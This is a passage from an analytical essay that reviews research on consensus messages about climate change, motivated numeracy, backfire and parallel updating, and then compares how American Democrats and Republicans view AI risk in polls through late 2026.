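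An invented example shows how far the bias could distort a person's idea of what scientists think. Suppose 90 of 100 scientists warn of a danger and 10 dismiss it. A skeptic accepts nine in ten of the scientists who share their view as real experts, but three in ten of the others. The skeptic will count 9 experts who dismiss the danger and 27 who warn of it, still a three-to-one majority for the warning. If the news instead quotes ten scientists from each side, the skeptic will count 9 who dismiss the danger and 3 who warn of it, and a believer with the same bias will count the reverse.

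So a bias in recognizing experts leads people to opposite beliefs about the consensus mainly when they don't see what share of scientists holds each view. A consensus message gives that share, so it could help even if Kahan's finding is correct, provided that people trust whoever did the counting.

### The gateway belief model

The best-known case for consensus messages comes from psychologist Sander van der Linden and climate communication researchers Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale and Edward Maibach of George Mason University. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015) reported that at least 97% of climate scientists had concluded that humans are causing climate change, but only 12% of Americans put the figure at 90% or higher.

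They propose that this estimate is a "gateway" to other views, so correcting it changes those views too. People who learn that scientists agree become more likely to believe that climate change is happening and that humans are causing it, and they worry about it more. These changes then make them more supportive of action.

To test this, the researchers asked 1,104 Americans to estimate the percentage of climate scientists who accept human-caused climate change and to rate their own views, all on scales from 0 to 100. Ten groups then saw different versions of the message that 97% of climate scientists agree, including plain text, pie charts and metaphors. A control group read unrelated news about Angelina Jolie and a *Star Wars* series. Everyone then answered the same questions again.

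The researchers reported that belief in climate change rose by 3.9 points, belief in human causation by 4.0, worry by 4.5 and support for action by 1.7. In 2017 Kahan pointed out in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* that these averages combine people who saw the message with people who read about *Star Wars*, so they don't show what the message did. He separated the groups using the data van der Linden and colleagues had made public. The table gives his results, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from his test statistics.

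| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Change in control group | Extra change with message | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement | 0.0 | +12.8 | 8.7 to 17.0 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | +1.6 | +2.5 | −1.0 to 6.0 |
| Share of change caused by humans | +0.5 | +3.9 | 1.0 to 6.9 |
| Worry | +2.0 | +2.8 | 0.3 to 5.3 |
| Support for action | −0.2 | +2.1 | −0.5 to 4.7 |

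The message clearly changed what people thought scientists believed. Its effects on their own views were much smaller, and two of the four could easily be due to chance. Kahan concluded that the experiment did not support the model's main prediction, that the message would increase support for action.

He was right that the original paper should have compared the groups, but he overstates the case when he writes that the message did not increase belief or support, because the intervals include gains of several points as well as zero. They are wide mainly because the control group had only 115 people, compared with 989 who saw a message. The first nanotechnology experiment also had too few people in one group, but there it was the group that read the text.

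Kahan also rejects one-tailed tests here because a message might move people the wrong way. But his own team defended such tests in 2006, and van der Linden and colleagues could defend them the same way. On a one-tailed test, the result for support has a p-value of about .05.

His criticism of the questions is stronger. The question about human causation told people to *assume* that climate change is happening, so someone who rejects it entirely could give a higher answer without accepting that it is real. The question about support asked whether "people" should do more or less to reduce climate change, without mentioning any policy or cost. More than a quarter of the control group gave the maximum answer of 100, which left little room to detect an increase.

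Even the large effect on estimates of agreement is open to doubt. Nearly a third of those who saw the message gave exactly 97% as their estimate afterward. They may have believed the figure, or they may have repeated it because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach, in *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?*, their 2017 reply, answer that they had hidden the purpose of the study among questions on other topics. They also cite an experiment on genetically modified food by Graham Dixon, in which an unrelated high number did not raise people's estimates of scientific agreement. That makes it unlikely that any large number would have done the same, but it doesn't rule out that some people were cooperating with the researchers.

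### Does one belief lead to the others?

Van der Linden and colleagues based their conclusion about the chain of effects on a structural equation model, a set of linked regressions that estimates how strongly a change in one belief predicts a change in the next. For instance, people who raised their estimate of scientific agreement by 10 points tended to raise their belief in climate change by 1.2 points.

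Kahan objects that only the first link in this chain is experimental. The researchers chose at random who saw the message, but not whose estimate of agreement would change. The later links rest on correlations across the whole sample, including the control group.

Van der Linden and colleagues reply that they modeled changes in each person's answers, not simply differences between people. They report that the message had no significant effect on the other variables once they controlled for perceived agreement. They add that an indirect effect can exist without a detectable total effect.

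The problem remains despite these fair statistical points, because a person who pays more attention the second time, or who wants to appear open-minded, may give higher answers to several questions. Those changes would be correlated even if none of them caused another. Controlling for perceived agreement doesn't solve this, because people's responses to the message are not random.

The model also implies that the message changes support very little, even if every link is causal. In their reply, van der Linden and colleagues put the message's indirect effect on support at 0.50 points on a 100-point scale, while perceived agreement rose by almost 13 points.

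### Republicans, Democrats and the two outcomes

The 2015 paper reported that the message influenced Republicans more than Democrats and did not increase polarization. Kahan's reanalysis allows a separate estimate for each party, again of how much more people who saw the message changed than the control group did.

| Outcome (0–100 scale) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
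| Estimate of scientific agreement | +6.2 | +12.2 | +27.7 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | +4.1 | −1.5 | +2.5 |
| Share of change caused by humans | +6.4 | −0.4 | +3.2 |
| Worry | +5.4 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| Support for action | +2.2 | +0.8 | +3.5 |

Republicans did change their estimates of scientific agreement much more. But part of the 27.7-point difference comes from an odd drop in the control group, where the average Republican estimate fell by about 10 points after people read entertainment news. Republicans who saw the message raised their estimates by about 17 points, and Democrats by about 10. Republicans may also have had more room to move, as van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who starts at 90% can rise only 7 points to reach 97%, compared with 47 points for someone who starts at 50%.

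The message's estimated effect on people's own belief in climate change was 1.6 points smaller among Republicans than among Democrats, but the true difference could have been about 10 points in either direction. So the experiment doesn't show whether the message brought the parties' beliefs closer together or pushed them apart.

The two sides often seem to contradict each other because they are discussing different outcomes. For example, each cites a 2017 working paper by Bolsen and Druckman against the other. Kahan reports that consensus messages in that study had no effect on support for climate policy and backfired among politically sophisticated Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues reply that members of every partisan group raised their estimates of scientific agreement. Both can be true, because someone can learn that nearly all climate scientists accept human-caused warming and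 still decide that those scientists are wrong.

### A larger test

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and Maibach (2019, *The Gateway Belief Model*) repeated the experiment with 6,301 Americans to test whether the small effects were real. Half saw the message, while the control group sorted words. To disguise the experiment's purpose, the researchers mixed the climate questions with others about drunk driving and the Apple Watch. They also told people that they would see a statement drawn at random from a large database, although everyone in the message group saw the same one.

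The reply to Kahan gives the results. Apart from the estimate of agreement, the researchers now used scales from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Change with message | Change in control group | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientific agreement (0–100) | +16.8 | +0.6 | 16.2 | 0.88 |
| Global warming is happening (1–7) | +0.21 | +0.08 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Humans are causing it (1–7) | +0.27 | +0.07 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
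| Worry (1–7) | +0.28 | +0.18 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Support for action (1–7) | +0.11 | +0.03 | 0.08 | 0.09 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, so the message did affect people's own views, at least for a few minutes. But the effects are as small as Kahan had suspected. A difference of 0.08 in support is equivalent to one person in twelve moving up one step on the seven-point scale and nobody else moving. The four effects on people's own views range from 1.3% to 3.3% of the full scale, slightly less than in the first experiment.

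Cohen's d is a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The values in the table must use the standard deviation of the changes in people's answers, not of the answers themselves. Answers to the question of whether warming is happening had a standard deviation of 1.75, and dividing by that gives the message an effect of 0.07 on this belief, half the published figure.

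Kahan had dismissed the idea of a much larger sample as a way to make trivial effects look significant. He was right that statistical significance doesn't make an effect important, but a larger sample also measures the size of an effect more precisely, which both sides needed.

Van der Linden and colleagues argue that a small gain from reading one sentence is encouraging, because a campaign would repeat that sentence many times. They also point out that Kahan once made a similar argument. When critics objected in 2003 that cultural worldviews explained only 1.6% of the variation in attitudes to gun control, he and Braman replied that small differences in individual opinion can have large political consequences.

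The 2019 paper also reports that conservatives, and people who had doubted climate change, were more likely than others to update toward the consensus. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Kahan's argument, in which people with opposed values would move apart after learning what scientists think. It is less of a problem for the 2011 finding, because people may doubt an individual scientist who contradicts them and still accept a count of all scientists. Van der Linden and colleagues also sorted people by party, ideology and prior attitudes, not by the two worldview scales. In the Zika experiment, Kahan's team had found effects with those scales that disappeared when it sorted people by left-right politics.

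### Backfire and duration

In 2016, John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky published the clearest report of backfire, in which information moves people away from the view it supports. They found that a consensus message made Americans who strongly supported free markets more distrustful of climate scientists. Kahan cites this result, but van der Linden and colleagues point out that Cook, Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker failed to repeat it in a larger American sample in 2017. In that sample, the message partly offset the influence of free-market ideology. Also in 2017, Dixon and two colleagues found that consensus messages neither changed beliefs about climate change nor backfired among conservatives.

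Together, these experiments give little reason to fear that a consensus message about climate change will divide the public. The evidence that it narrows disagreement about what scientists think is stronger than the evidence that it narrows disagreement about the climate. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology published an article in favor of the gateway model that makes a similarly modest claim. It describes shared knowledge of the consensus as a stepping stone toward bipartisan agreement and grants that the approach is no panacea.

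It is less clear that the gains last. Tatyana Deryugina and Olga Shurchkov followed people for six months in a study published in 2016. According to Kahan, people who read a consensus message at first thought it more likely that humans were causing climate change, but did not become more supportive of climate policies. Six months later, their beliefs no longer differed significantly from their beliefs before the message. Some of the effect may have survived undetected, but the result is poor support for the idea that a single message starts a lasting chain of changes.

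Campaigns can repeat the message, but opponents can answer it, and in ordinary politics many people will hear both. Van der Linden and colleagues report that misleading counterclaims can cancel the effect of a consensus message, although warning people about such claims beforehand helps protect it. Kahan notes that climate advocates had publicized the consensus for more than a decade with little visible progress. Van der Linden and colleagues blame limited exposure and organized misinformation. They also cite surveys by Lawrence Hamilton in which awareness of the consensus and belief in human-caused climate change rose together over six years. But such trends can't show which belief changed the other, or whether something else changed both.

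### What the message needs

The climate message depends on unusually favorable facts. Researchers have surveyed climate scientists and reviewed thousands of papers, and several methods gave about the same answer to a precise question. The result fits into one short, true sentence: "97% of climate scientists have concluded that human-caused climate change is happening."

The figure was also much higher than people expected. In the larger experiment, the average starting estimate was 67%, about 30 points too low, and the message closed a little over half of that gap. If the true figure had been 67%, the average person would have learned nothing from the message. An honest message giving a figure of 50% would probably have lowered people's estimates, and perhaps their concern as well. Van der Linden and colleagues cite evidence that even a small amount of scientific dissent reduces support for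 environmental policy. Experts disagree much more about AI catastrophe, which is a serious obstacle for a similar message on that subject.

The sentence is also about a cause, not about how bad the consequences will be or what anyone should do. Van der Linden and colleagues consider this one reason the message affects support for action less than beliefs about the science. A consensus message about the size of a danger might affect worry and support more directly. But experts would have to agree on a probability or a level of harm, and the message would have to say which experts were counted and exactly what they agreed on.

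## Later tests of whether information drives groups apart, 2012 to 2026

While others studied what happens when people learn how many scientists agree, Kahan's team studied the people best able to judge the science for themselves. It found that the Americans who understood science best were the most divided over climate change. If Americans argued about climate change because they didn't understand the evidence, this group should have been the closest to agreement. The team then ran an experiment to find out why the group was so divided, and many other researchers have tried to repeat that experiment.

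### Science literacy and climate change

*The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk of climate change from 0 to 10, answered questions about basic physics and biology, and solved 14 mathematical word problems that measured numeracy, the ability to understand and use quantitative information.

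People who knew more science were slightly less concerned about climate change (r = −0.05), and so were more numerate people (r = −0.09). A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. But among egalitarian communitarians, concern rose slightly with a combined score for science literacy and numeracy (r = 0.08), while among hierarchical individualists it fell (r = −0.12). The gap between the two groups was therefore widest among respondents with the highest scores. The researchers found the same pattern for nuclear power.

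These correlations are very weak. Based on their squares, the combined score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in concern among egalitarian communitarians and 1.4% among hierarchical individualists. On average, egalitarian communitarians rated the risk at 7.4 and hierarchical individualists rated it at 3.15, a gap of 4.25 points. If ratings within each type had a standard deviation of about 3 points, the gap would have been about 3.7 points among people who scored one standard deviation below average and 4.9 among those who scored one above. So most of the division was already there among people who knew little science.

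A survey also can't show why the gap grows. Kahan and colleagues suggest that capable people are better at finding evidence for their group's position and explaining away evidence against it. But people who know a lot of science probably follow politics more closely too, so they may just know better what their side believes. The researchers called their interpretation provisional and said experiments should test it.

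### Reading a table about gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues ran such an experiment with 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013 and reported it in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). Each subject saw a table of results from an invented study and had to say what it showed. Some read about a new skin cream and others about a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also varied the column headings, so that the same four numbers showed a benefit in one version and a harm in the other.

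The researchers chose numbers that would mislead anyone who only glanced at them. In an invented example of the same kind, 200 patients who used a cream got better and 80 got worse, while 100 patients who didn't use it got better and 20 got worse. Among patients who used the cream, 2.5 got better for every one who got worse, compared with 5 among those who didn't, so the cream did harm. A reader who compared 200 only with 80, or only with 100, would wrongly conclude that the cream works.

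59% of subjects gave the wrong answer. Numeracy helped on the skin cream problem, which 75% of the most numerate tenth got right. It helped on the gun ban problem mainly when the right answer suited the subject's politics. The researchers estimated that partisans with low numeracy were 25 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer favored their side than when it favored the other, and that the difference was 45 points for partisans with high numeracy.

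Kahan and colleagues explain this by saying that numerate people are more likely to check the numbers when their first impression conflicts with their politics. A numerate liberal who at first thinks the gun ban failed has a reason to check and discover the mistake, but one who at first thinks it worked has no such reason and stops there. On this account, teaching people to reason better would not reduce political disagreement about facts and might make it worse.

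The estimate behind this conclusion is imprecise. The political difference was 20 points larger at high numeracy than at low numeracy, with a margin of error of plus or minus 16 points. High numeracy meant seven correct answers on the numeracy test, and only about a tenth of the sample did that well. If equal numbers of people saw each version, about 55 of those high scorers saw a table about guns.

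### Attempts to repeat the numeracy result

Most other teams have not found the effect. In *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) count one independent success (in an Australian sample), six failures and three mixed results. They class Persson and colleagues' *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) as mixed, while *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, a philosophical article on the experiment, lists it with the failures. The labels can differ because the theory makes two claims, that people favor answers that suit their politics and that numeracy strengthens this tendency, and an experiment might confirm only the first.

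An early study by Ballarini and Sloman, who were testing a way to reduce bias, failed to find the effect. In 2017, Kahan and Ellen Peters argued in reply that the effect would show up only in a large sample that represented ordinary Americans, and that small convenience samples could easily miss it. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's website used the failure as an example of how hard it can be to decide whether a study counts as a replication.

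Stagnaro and colleagues designed their experiment to answer the objection about samples. In January 2022 they recruited 2,355 people from AmeriSpeak, a panel that represents the American population. One of the original researchers had agreed beforehand that the panel was representative enough. They used the original numbers in the table and five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

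Subjects were 9 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer suited their politics, so they showed the basic bias. But numeracy improved accuracy by 11 points, apparently per standard deviation, whether or not the answer suited them. The two improvements differed by 0.2 points, with a 95% interval of about −4 to 4 if the printed upper limit of 0.0043 is a misprint for 0.043. The original result corresponds to a difference of roughly 10 points per standard deviation. That figure should be somewhat larger than the new one because it describes fairly committed partisans, but even half of it would fall outside the new interval.

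For gun control alone, the pattern was reversed. Political bias was 19 points in the less numerate half of the sample and 2 points in the more numerate half. Only about 470 people saw that topic, and the reversal could be due to chance, but it does not support the original finding, which was also about gun control.

The wider research on numeracy is also mixed. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* describes some studies that find more one-sided judgment among numerate people, some that find less, and some that find no clear difference.

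This weakens what Kahan's team considered its most compelling evidence from the Zika experiment, that the most scientifically capable subjects were the most one-sided about the virus. That result may be right for Zika, but the best-known experiment supporting the general idea that more capable people are more one-sided did not replicate in a sample twice as large. The simpler finding that people tend to favor conclusions that suit their side did replicate, with an effect of about 9 points.

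### Tests for backfire

*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* reports three experiments by Guess and Coppock on whether evidence against people's opinions makes them hold those opinions more strongly, which would be a more extreme response than a biased reading of the evidence. In each experiment, they first recorded what people thought and later assigned them at random to receive different information. They looked for this effect in each group's average answers.

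In the gun control experiment, 2,122 people from a nationally representative sample took a survey in June 2016, about ten days after a mass shooting in Orlando, Florida. Some saw invented findings that gun laws save lives, some saw findings that they don't, and some saw no findings. Findings against gun control lowered support for stricter laws by 7 percentage points among people who had favored them and by 3 points among people who had opposed them, but only the 7-point drop was statistically significant. Findings in favor raised support by 1 and 2 points respectively, which could be due to chance. An index of more specific gun policies hardly changed.

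In the minimum wage experiment, 1,169 volunteers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched videos. People who saw two videos in favor of an increase named a higher ideal minimum wage than people who saw one on each side. The difference was $0.60 among opponents, $1.51 among moderates and $1.40 among supporters. Two videos against an increase lowered the figure by $0.70, $0.93 and $1.70, respectively.

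For their death penalty experiment, Guess and Coppock adapted the invented studies that Lord and colleagues had used in 1979. They recruited 686 people from Mechanical Turk (corrected from 683 in later errata), nearly all with firm views. Each person read two studies, each finding that executions reduce crime, that they increase it, or neither. Among both supporters and opponents, belief in deterrence was about one point higher on a seven-point scale for people who read two studies favorable to the death penalty than for those who read two unfavorable ones.

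This pattern, in which groups that start with different views move in the same direction by similar amounts, is called parallel updating. Opinions about whether the death penalty is a good thing moved less in parallel. The same change in evidence shifted supporters by 0.68 points and opponents by only 0.23. Opponents learned roughly as much from the studies as supporters did, but what they learned changed their opinion of the death penalty less, perhaps because many opposed executions for moral reasons.

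Across the three experiments, 23 of the 24 estimated effects on supporters and opponents were in the direction of the information, and 11 were statistically significant. Guess and Coppock calculate that this would almost never happen by chance. They treat the 24 estimates as independent, although many come from the same people answering related questions. Even so, the results are far from what we would expect if contrary evidence usually backfired.

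Guess and Coppock also used a statistical model to predict each person's reaction from all the characteristics they had measured. Nobody's predicted backfire was clearly different from zero. They acknowledge that an average can still hide a few people who reacted against the information for reasons they had not measured. In the minimum wage and death penalty experiments, the effects were smaller but still present at least ten days later.

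Earlier evidence of backfire had come mainly from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, who reported in 2010 that correcting a false claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq made conservatives more likely to believe it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of that experiment on different issues and, according to Guess and Coppock, found backfire in only one. Wood and Porter's complete project covered 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and they concluded that none of their corrections reliably produced backfire.

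Backfire may still happen occasionally. Guess and Coppock point to two studies by Nyhan and colleagues in which correcting false beliefs about vaccines made reluctant people less willing to be vaccinated. They also speculate that evidence could drive people apart in an argument where the two sides routinely insult each other, which is close to Kahan's later view that antagonistic messages cause polarization. *Persuasion in Parallel* (2023), a book by Coppock, extends the case for parallel updating with original experiments, replications and reanalyses, including the one on the minimum wage.

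### What happened when people read both sides

Most of these results concern one-sided information, whereas Kahan's 2006 subjects read about benefits and risks together. Two of Guess and Coppock's experiments included a closer equivalent. In one, some people watched one video for and one against a higher minimum wage, while others watched two neutral videos about wage laws. In the other, some people read one study for and one against the death penalty, while others read two inconclusive studies.

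Guess and Coppock don't discuss how mixed information changed the gap between supporters and opponents, but the change can be calculated from their regression tables. The figures below show how much higher or lower people's answers were with mixed information than with neutral or inconclusive information. The change in the gap is the supporters' figure minus the opponents'.

| Outcome | Opponents | Supporters | Change in gap | 95% interval |
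|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal minimum wage (dollars) | +0.60 | +0.49 | −0.11 | −0.79 to 0.57 |
| Favor raising the minimum wage (1–7) | −0.34 | −0.07 | +0.27 | −0.32 to 0.86 |
| Favor the death penalty (1–7) | +0.06 | +0.19 | +0.13 | −0.24 to 0.50 |
| Believe it reduces crime (1–7) | +0.30 | +0.28 | −0.02 | −0.48 to 0.44 |

None of the four changes differs clearly from zero. In 2006, the gap between the main cultural types changed by 0.32 on a scale spanning 3 points, or 0.64 on a seven-point scale. Both intervals for the death penalty exclude a change that large, but they allow a smaller one. Lord and colleagues had found that mixed evidence drove supporters and opponents far apart, but they had asked students how much their opinions had changed. Guess and Coppock compared the opinions themselves, which is a better test because people can believe their opinions have changed when they haven't.

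The minimum wage evidence is weaker, because only 93 people watched the neutral videos. It also contains a hint of polarization. On the seven-point question, the standard deviation of opinions was 2.09 when an older presenter argued each side, compared with 1.64 both after the neutral videos and when both presenters were young. But opinions may spread out without anybody moving the wrong way, since some people may respond more strongly than others.

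### How two reasonable readers can end up apart

When a balanced text pushes people apart, they may not be protecting their group. Suppose two readers both start with odds of 1 to 1 that a technology's benefits outweigh its risks. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, each reader multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of seeing the evidence if the benefits outweigh the risks, divided by the probability of seeing it if they don't.

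Reader A finds the text about benefits fairly convincing and multiplies the odds by 3, but finds the text about risks weak and divides by only 1.5. Reader B has the opposite reaction, multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 3.

| | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 1 (50%) |
| After the benefit text alone | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1.5 to 1 (60%) |
| After the risk text alone | 1 to 1.5 (40%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |
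| After both | 2 to 1 (67%) | 1 to 2 (33%) |

After reading both texts, A puts the odds at two to one that the benefits outweigh the risks, and B puts them at two to one against. They started with the same opinion, read the same texts and calculated correctly.

A difference in trust is enough to produce these numbers. Say that a reliable writer would produce the benefit text with a probability of 0.9 if the benefits really outweigh the risks and 0.1 if they don't, while an unreliable writer would produce it half the time in either case. For a reader who thinks the writer is reliable with probability *t*, the likelihood ratio is:

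(0.5 + 0.4*t*) / (0.5 − 0.4*t*)

The ratio is 3 if *t* is 0.625 and 1.5 if *t* is 0.25. The same formula works in reverse for the text about risks. Reader A may remember health scares that came to nothing, and Reader B may remember products whose makers hid the dangers, so they can respond differently to the text without either of them wanting a particular answer.

In any experiment that compares cultural or political groups, researchers can randomly assign who reads a text but not what values the readers hold. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians also differ in what they have read, whom they trust and what they already believe. If they react differently to a text about nanotechnology, any of those differences could be the reason.

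Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a version of this objection in 2021. As Stagnaro and colleagues summarize it, people who reason well may rely more on their prior beliefs about a subject without being more loyal to their party. A Democrat who has read a lot of research on gun laws has reason to doubt a table that contradicts that research. Party and prior belief usually go together, so the original numeracy experiment could not separate their effects.

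Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate the effect of political identity from that of prior beliefs by controlling for what people already believed about the topic. The advantage from an answer that suited a person's politics fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, while an answer that fit their prior beliefs gave a separate advantage of 6.1 points. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that political identity has some influence of its own. A brief survey measures prior beliefs only roughly, so the estimated effect of identity may include the effects of beliefs the survey missed.

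Subjects in these experiments also had to say what the table showed, not whether gun control works, so a misreading was wrong whatever they already believed. But people may sensibly check the numbers again when an answer surprises them, and may not when it is the one they expected. With that habit, even people with no political loyalties would answer correctly more often when the careless answer was the surprising one.

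Kahan could reply that values may determine whom readers trust. If Reader A trusts industry because it fits A's idea of a good society, A's values have shaped the likelihood ratio, and cultural cognition is part of the Bayesian update. The Bayesian account describes how the readers diverge but doesn't explain why they assign different ratios. Guess and Coppock note that Bayesian models are compatible with a wide range of results, even backfire, so a good fit to the data is only weak evidence for such a model.

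The two accounts make different predictions about what would reduce disagreement among readers. Researchers could test them by showing people a source's record, such as how often its warnings turned out to be right. If readers disagree only because of their experience with such sources, a good record should bring their judgments of the source's next warning closer together. If they are defending their group's position, they should find reasons to dismiss the record too, at least when the warning is unwelcome.

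### Settled opinions and new technologies

The example of the two invented readers also shows why parallel updating doesn't refute the nanotechnology experiments. Both readers became more favorable after reading about benefits alone and less favorable after reading about risks alone, so Guess and Coppock would have found no backfire in either case. The readers diverged only when they read both texts, because they gave the two sides different weights. An experiment that uses one-sided evidence can miss this divergence.

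The topics also matter, because by 2016 Americans had heard arguments about guns and the death penalty for decades. One more study adds little to what they know, and they can tell immediately which side it supports. Someone who has never heard of nanotechnology has little to go on except general attitudes toward business and government, so those attitudes could have more influence than they do on a familiar question like the death penalty.

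But unfamiliarity could also make division less likely. People who have never heard of a technology don't know what their group thinks about it and have no earlier statement to defend. On Kahan's revised account, very few facts become symbols of group identity, so new subjects should usually be less divisive. Experiments on familiar issues can't show which influence is stronger.

The division in the 2006 experiment is still possible after this later work, but it is less likely to be large. In the rerun of the death penalty experiment, mixed evidence produced no clear polarization even among people with firm and opposed opinions. That removes much of the support for the argument that biased assimilation generally makes mixed evidence divisive and that nanotechnology was one more example. Kahan's result now depends more on the nanotechnology data themselves, which are too imprecise to support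 it strongly.

### Do the worldview scales measure something besides politics?

Guess and Coppock divided their subjects by opinion, party and ideology, not by hierarchy and individualism. A supporter of cultural cognition could object that these were the wrong groups, since the main effects in the Zika experiment had appeared only with the worldview scales.

Kahan and colleagues gave their main defense of the worldview scales in the 2012 climate survey. They describe the correlation between worldviews and political orientation as modest. The average hierarchical individualist in that sample was a slightly conservative independent who leaned Republican, and the average egalitarian communitarian was a slightly liberal independent who leaned Democratic. Yet the two types disagreed more about climate change than the researchers' political measures predicted for conservative Republicans and liberal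 Democrats, so the scales measure more than party membership.

The scales could still be measuring political opinion, in more detail. One statement on the individualism scale concerns whether "government should put limits on the choices individuals can make" for the good of society. Someone who objects to government limits has a reason to dislike climate policy, and may play down the risk to resist the policy. The scales may predict concern about climate change so well partly because they measure attitudes that are already part of the climate dispute, and measure them much more directly than party membership does.

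The scales also predict some opinions far better than others. On climate change, the two main types were 4.25 points apart on a scale where the whole sample had a standard deviation of 3.4, a very large difference for survey research. On nanotechnology in 2006, worldviews barely predicted opinion before people read about risks and benefits. This fits Kahan's revised theory, in which values matter once a subject has become a symbol of group membership. But the climate results are therefore weak evidence of how strongly values would shape opinion on a subject that is still new.

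Another difficulty is that researchers can choose between the measures. Kahan's team used worldviews for nanotechnology and Zika but a combination of party and ideology for the gun control experiment. They said they wanted the gun results to be accessible and comparable with other people's work, and that worldviews gave the same results with "even more dramatic" effects. That is reassuring about the gun data, but the evidence would be more convincing if researchers always named their main measure in advance and reported results for both. Otherwise they have two chances to find a significant result, and readers can't tell how many of the significant results depend on that choice.

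The scales may also work less well outside the United States. Some of their statements refer to American arguments, such as one on inequality between "whites and people of color." In a country with different divisions, people might not answer consistently, or their answers might be unrelated to their views on technology. One attempt to repeat the numeracy result succeeded in Australia, while others failed with Swedish and Western European samples. These attempts are only indirect evidence about the scales, because they tested a different part of the theory.

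If only representative American samples count, as Kahan and Peters insist, the European failures can be set aside, but the Australian success shouldn't count for much either. Douglas and Wildavsky proposed that communities in general select their dangers to suit their way of life, so a version of the theory that works only among Americans would need to explain what is special about American groups.

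## Do values and party divide opinion on AI risk? Evidence to late 2026

In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans thought the growth of AI carried a high risk of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). Three years earlier, Republicans were more concerned about AI than Democrats. The parties now differ in the direction that cultural cognition predicts, but the gap is probably much smaller than the public's divide over climate change. Most people in both parties want the government to do more about AI.

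These polls record respondents' party but not how hierarchical or individualist they are, so they test Kahan's theory only indirectly. Since hierarchical individualists tend to lean Republican and egalitarian communitarians Democratic, the theory predicts that Democrats will worry more about AI. The two cultural types may be further apart on AI than the parties are, as they were on climate change.

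### How the parties changed places

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In 2023, about 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the figures were 50% and 51%, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). Democrats had started at 31% in 2021. (Pew counts independents who lean toward a party as members of it.)

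The theory predicts that hierarchical individualists will dismiss warnings about a new industry, but in the early figures the party they lean toward was the more concerned one for at least two years. Perhaps many conservatives associated AI with technology companies they already distrusted. Kahan's revised account allows for this, because it treats a technology's meaning as dependent on its particular history. But the account would fit whichever party was more concerned, so it doesn't predict which one will be.

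Two academic surveys from 2025 also found little division. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed in April 2025 that AI would threaten the future of humanity. Strict government regulation had the support of 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Party made no significant difference to views on regulation once the researchers controlled for other characteristics. But one of those characteristics was ideology, which overlaps heavily with party, so the control may have removed part of the partisan division.

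The other survey comes from a University of Wisconsin team that includes Dietram Scheufele, who surveyed opinion on nanotechnology in 2004. For *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. On a five-point scale of risk to society, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two answers. The team concluded, as it had in its 2022 report, that AI was not a polarized issue.

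But worry was already growing faster among Democrats. Between December 2023 and December 2025, the share of registered voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose 7 points overall, 10 among Democrats and 13 among liberals, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

The best evidence for 2026 comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because the center asked largely the same people the same questions twice. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 people answered both times.

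| Answer | Democrats, spring | Democrats, summer | Republicans, spring | Republicans, summer | Gap, spring | Gap, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% | 80% | 53% | 58% | 24 | 22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% | 69% | 39% | 54% | 18 | 15 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 45% | 41% | 38% | 36% | 7 | 5 |

The parties moved together on all three questions. Opposition to data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI systems, rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans in about four months. This looks like parallel updating outside the laboratory, although nobody controlled what people heard between the surveys. Samples of this size could not detect a change of a few points in the gap between the parties on any question.

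Polls from the autumn show larger differences. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In the October poll for ABC News, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society.

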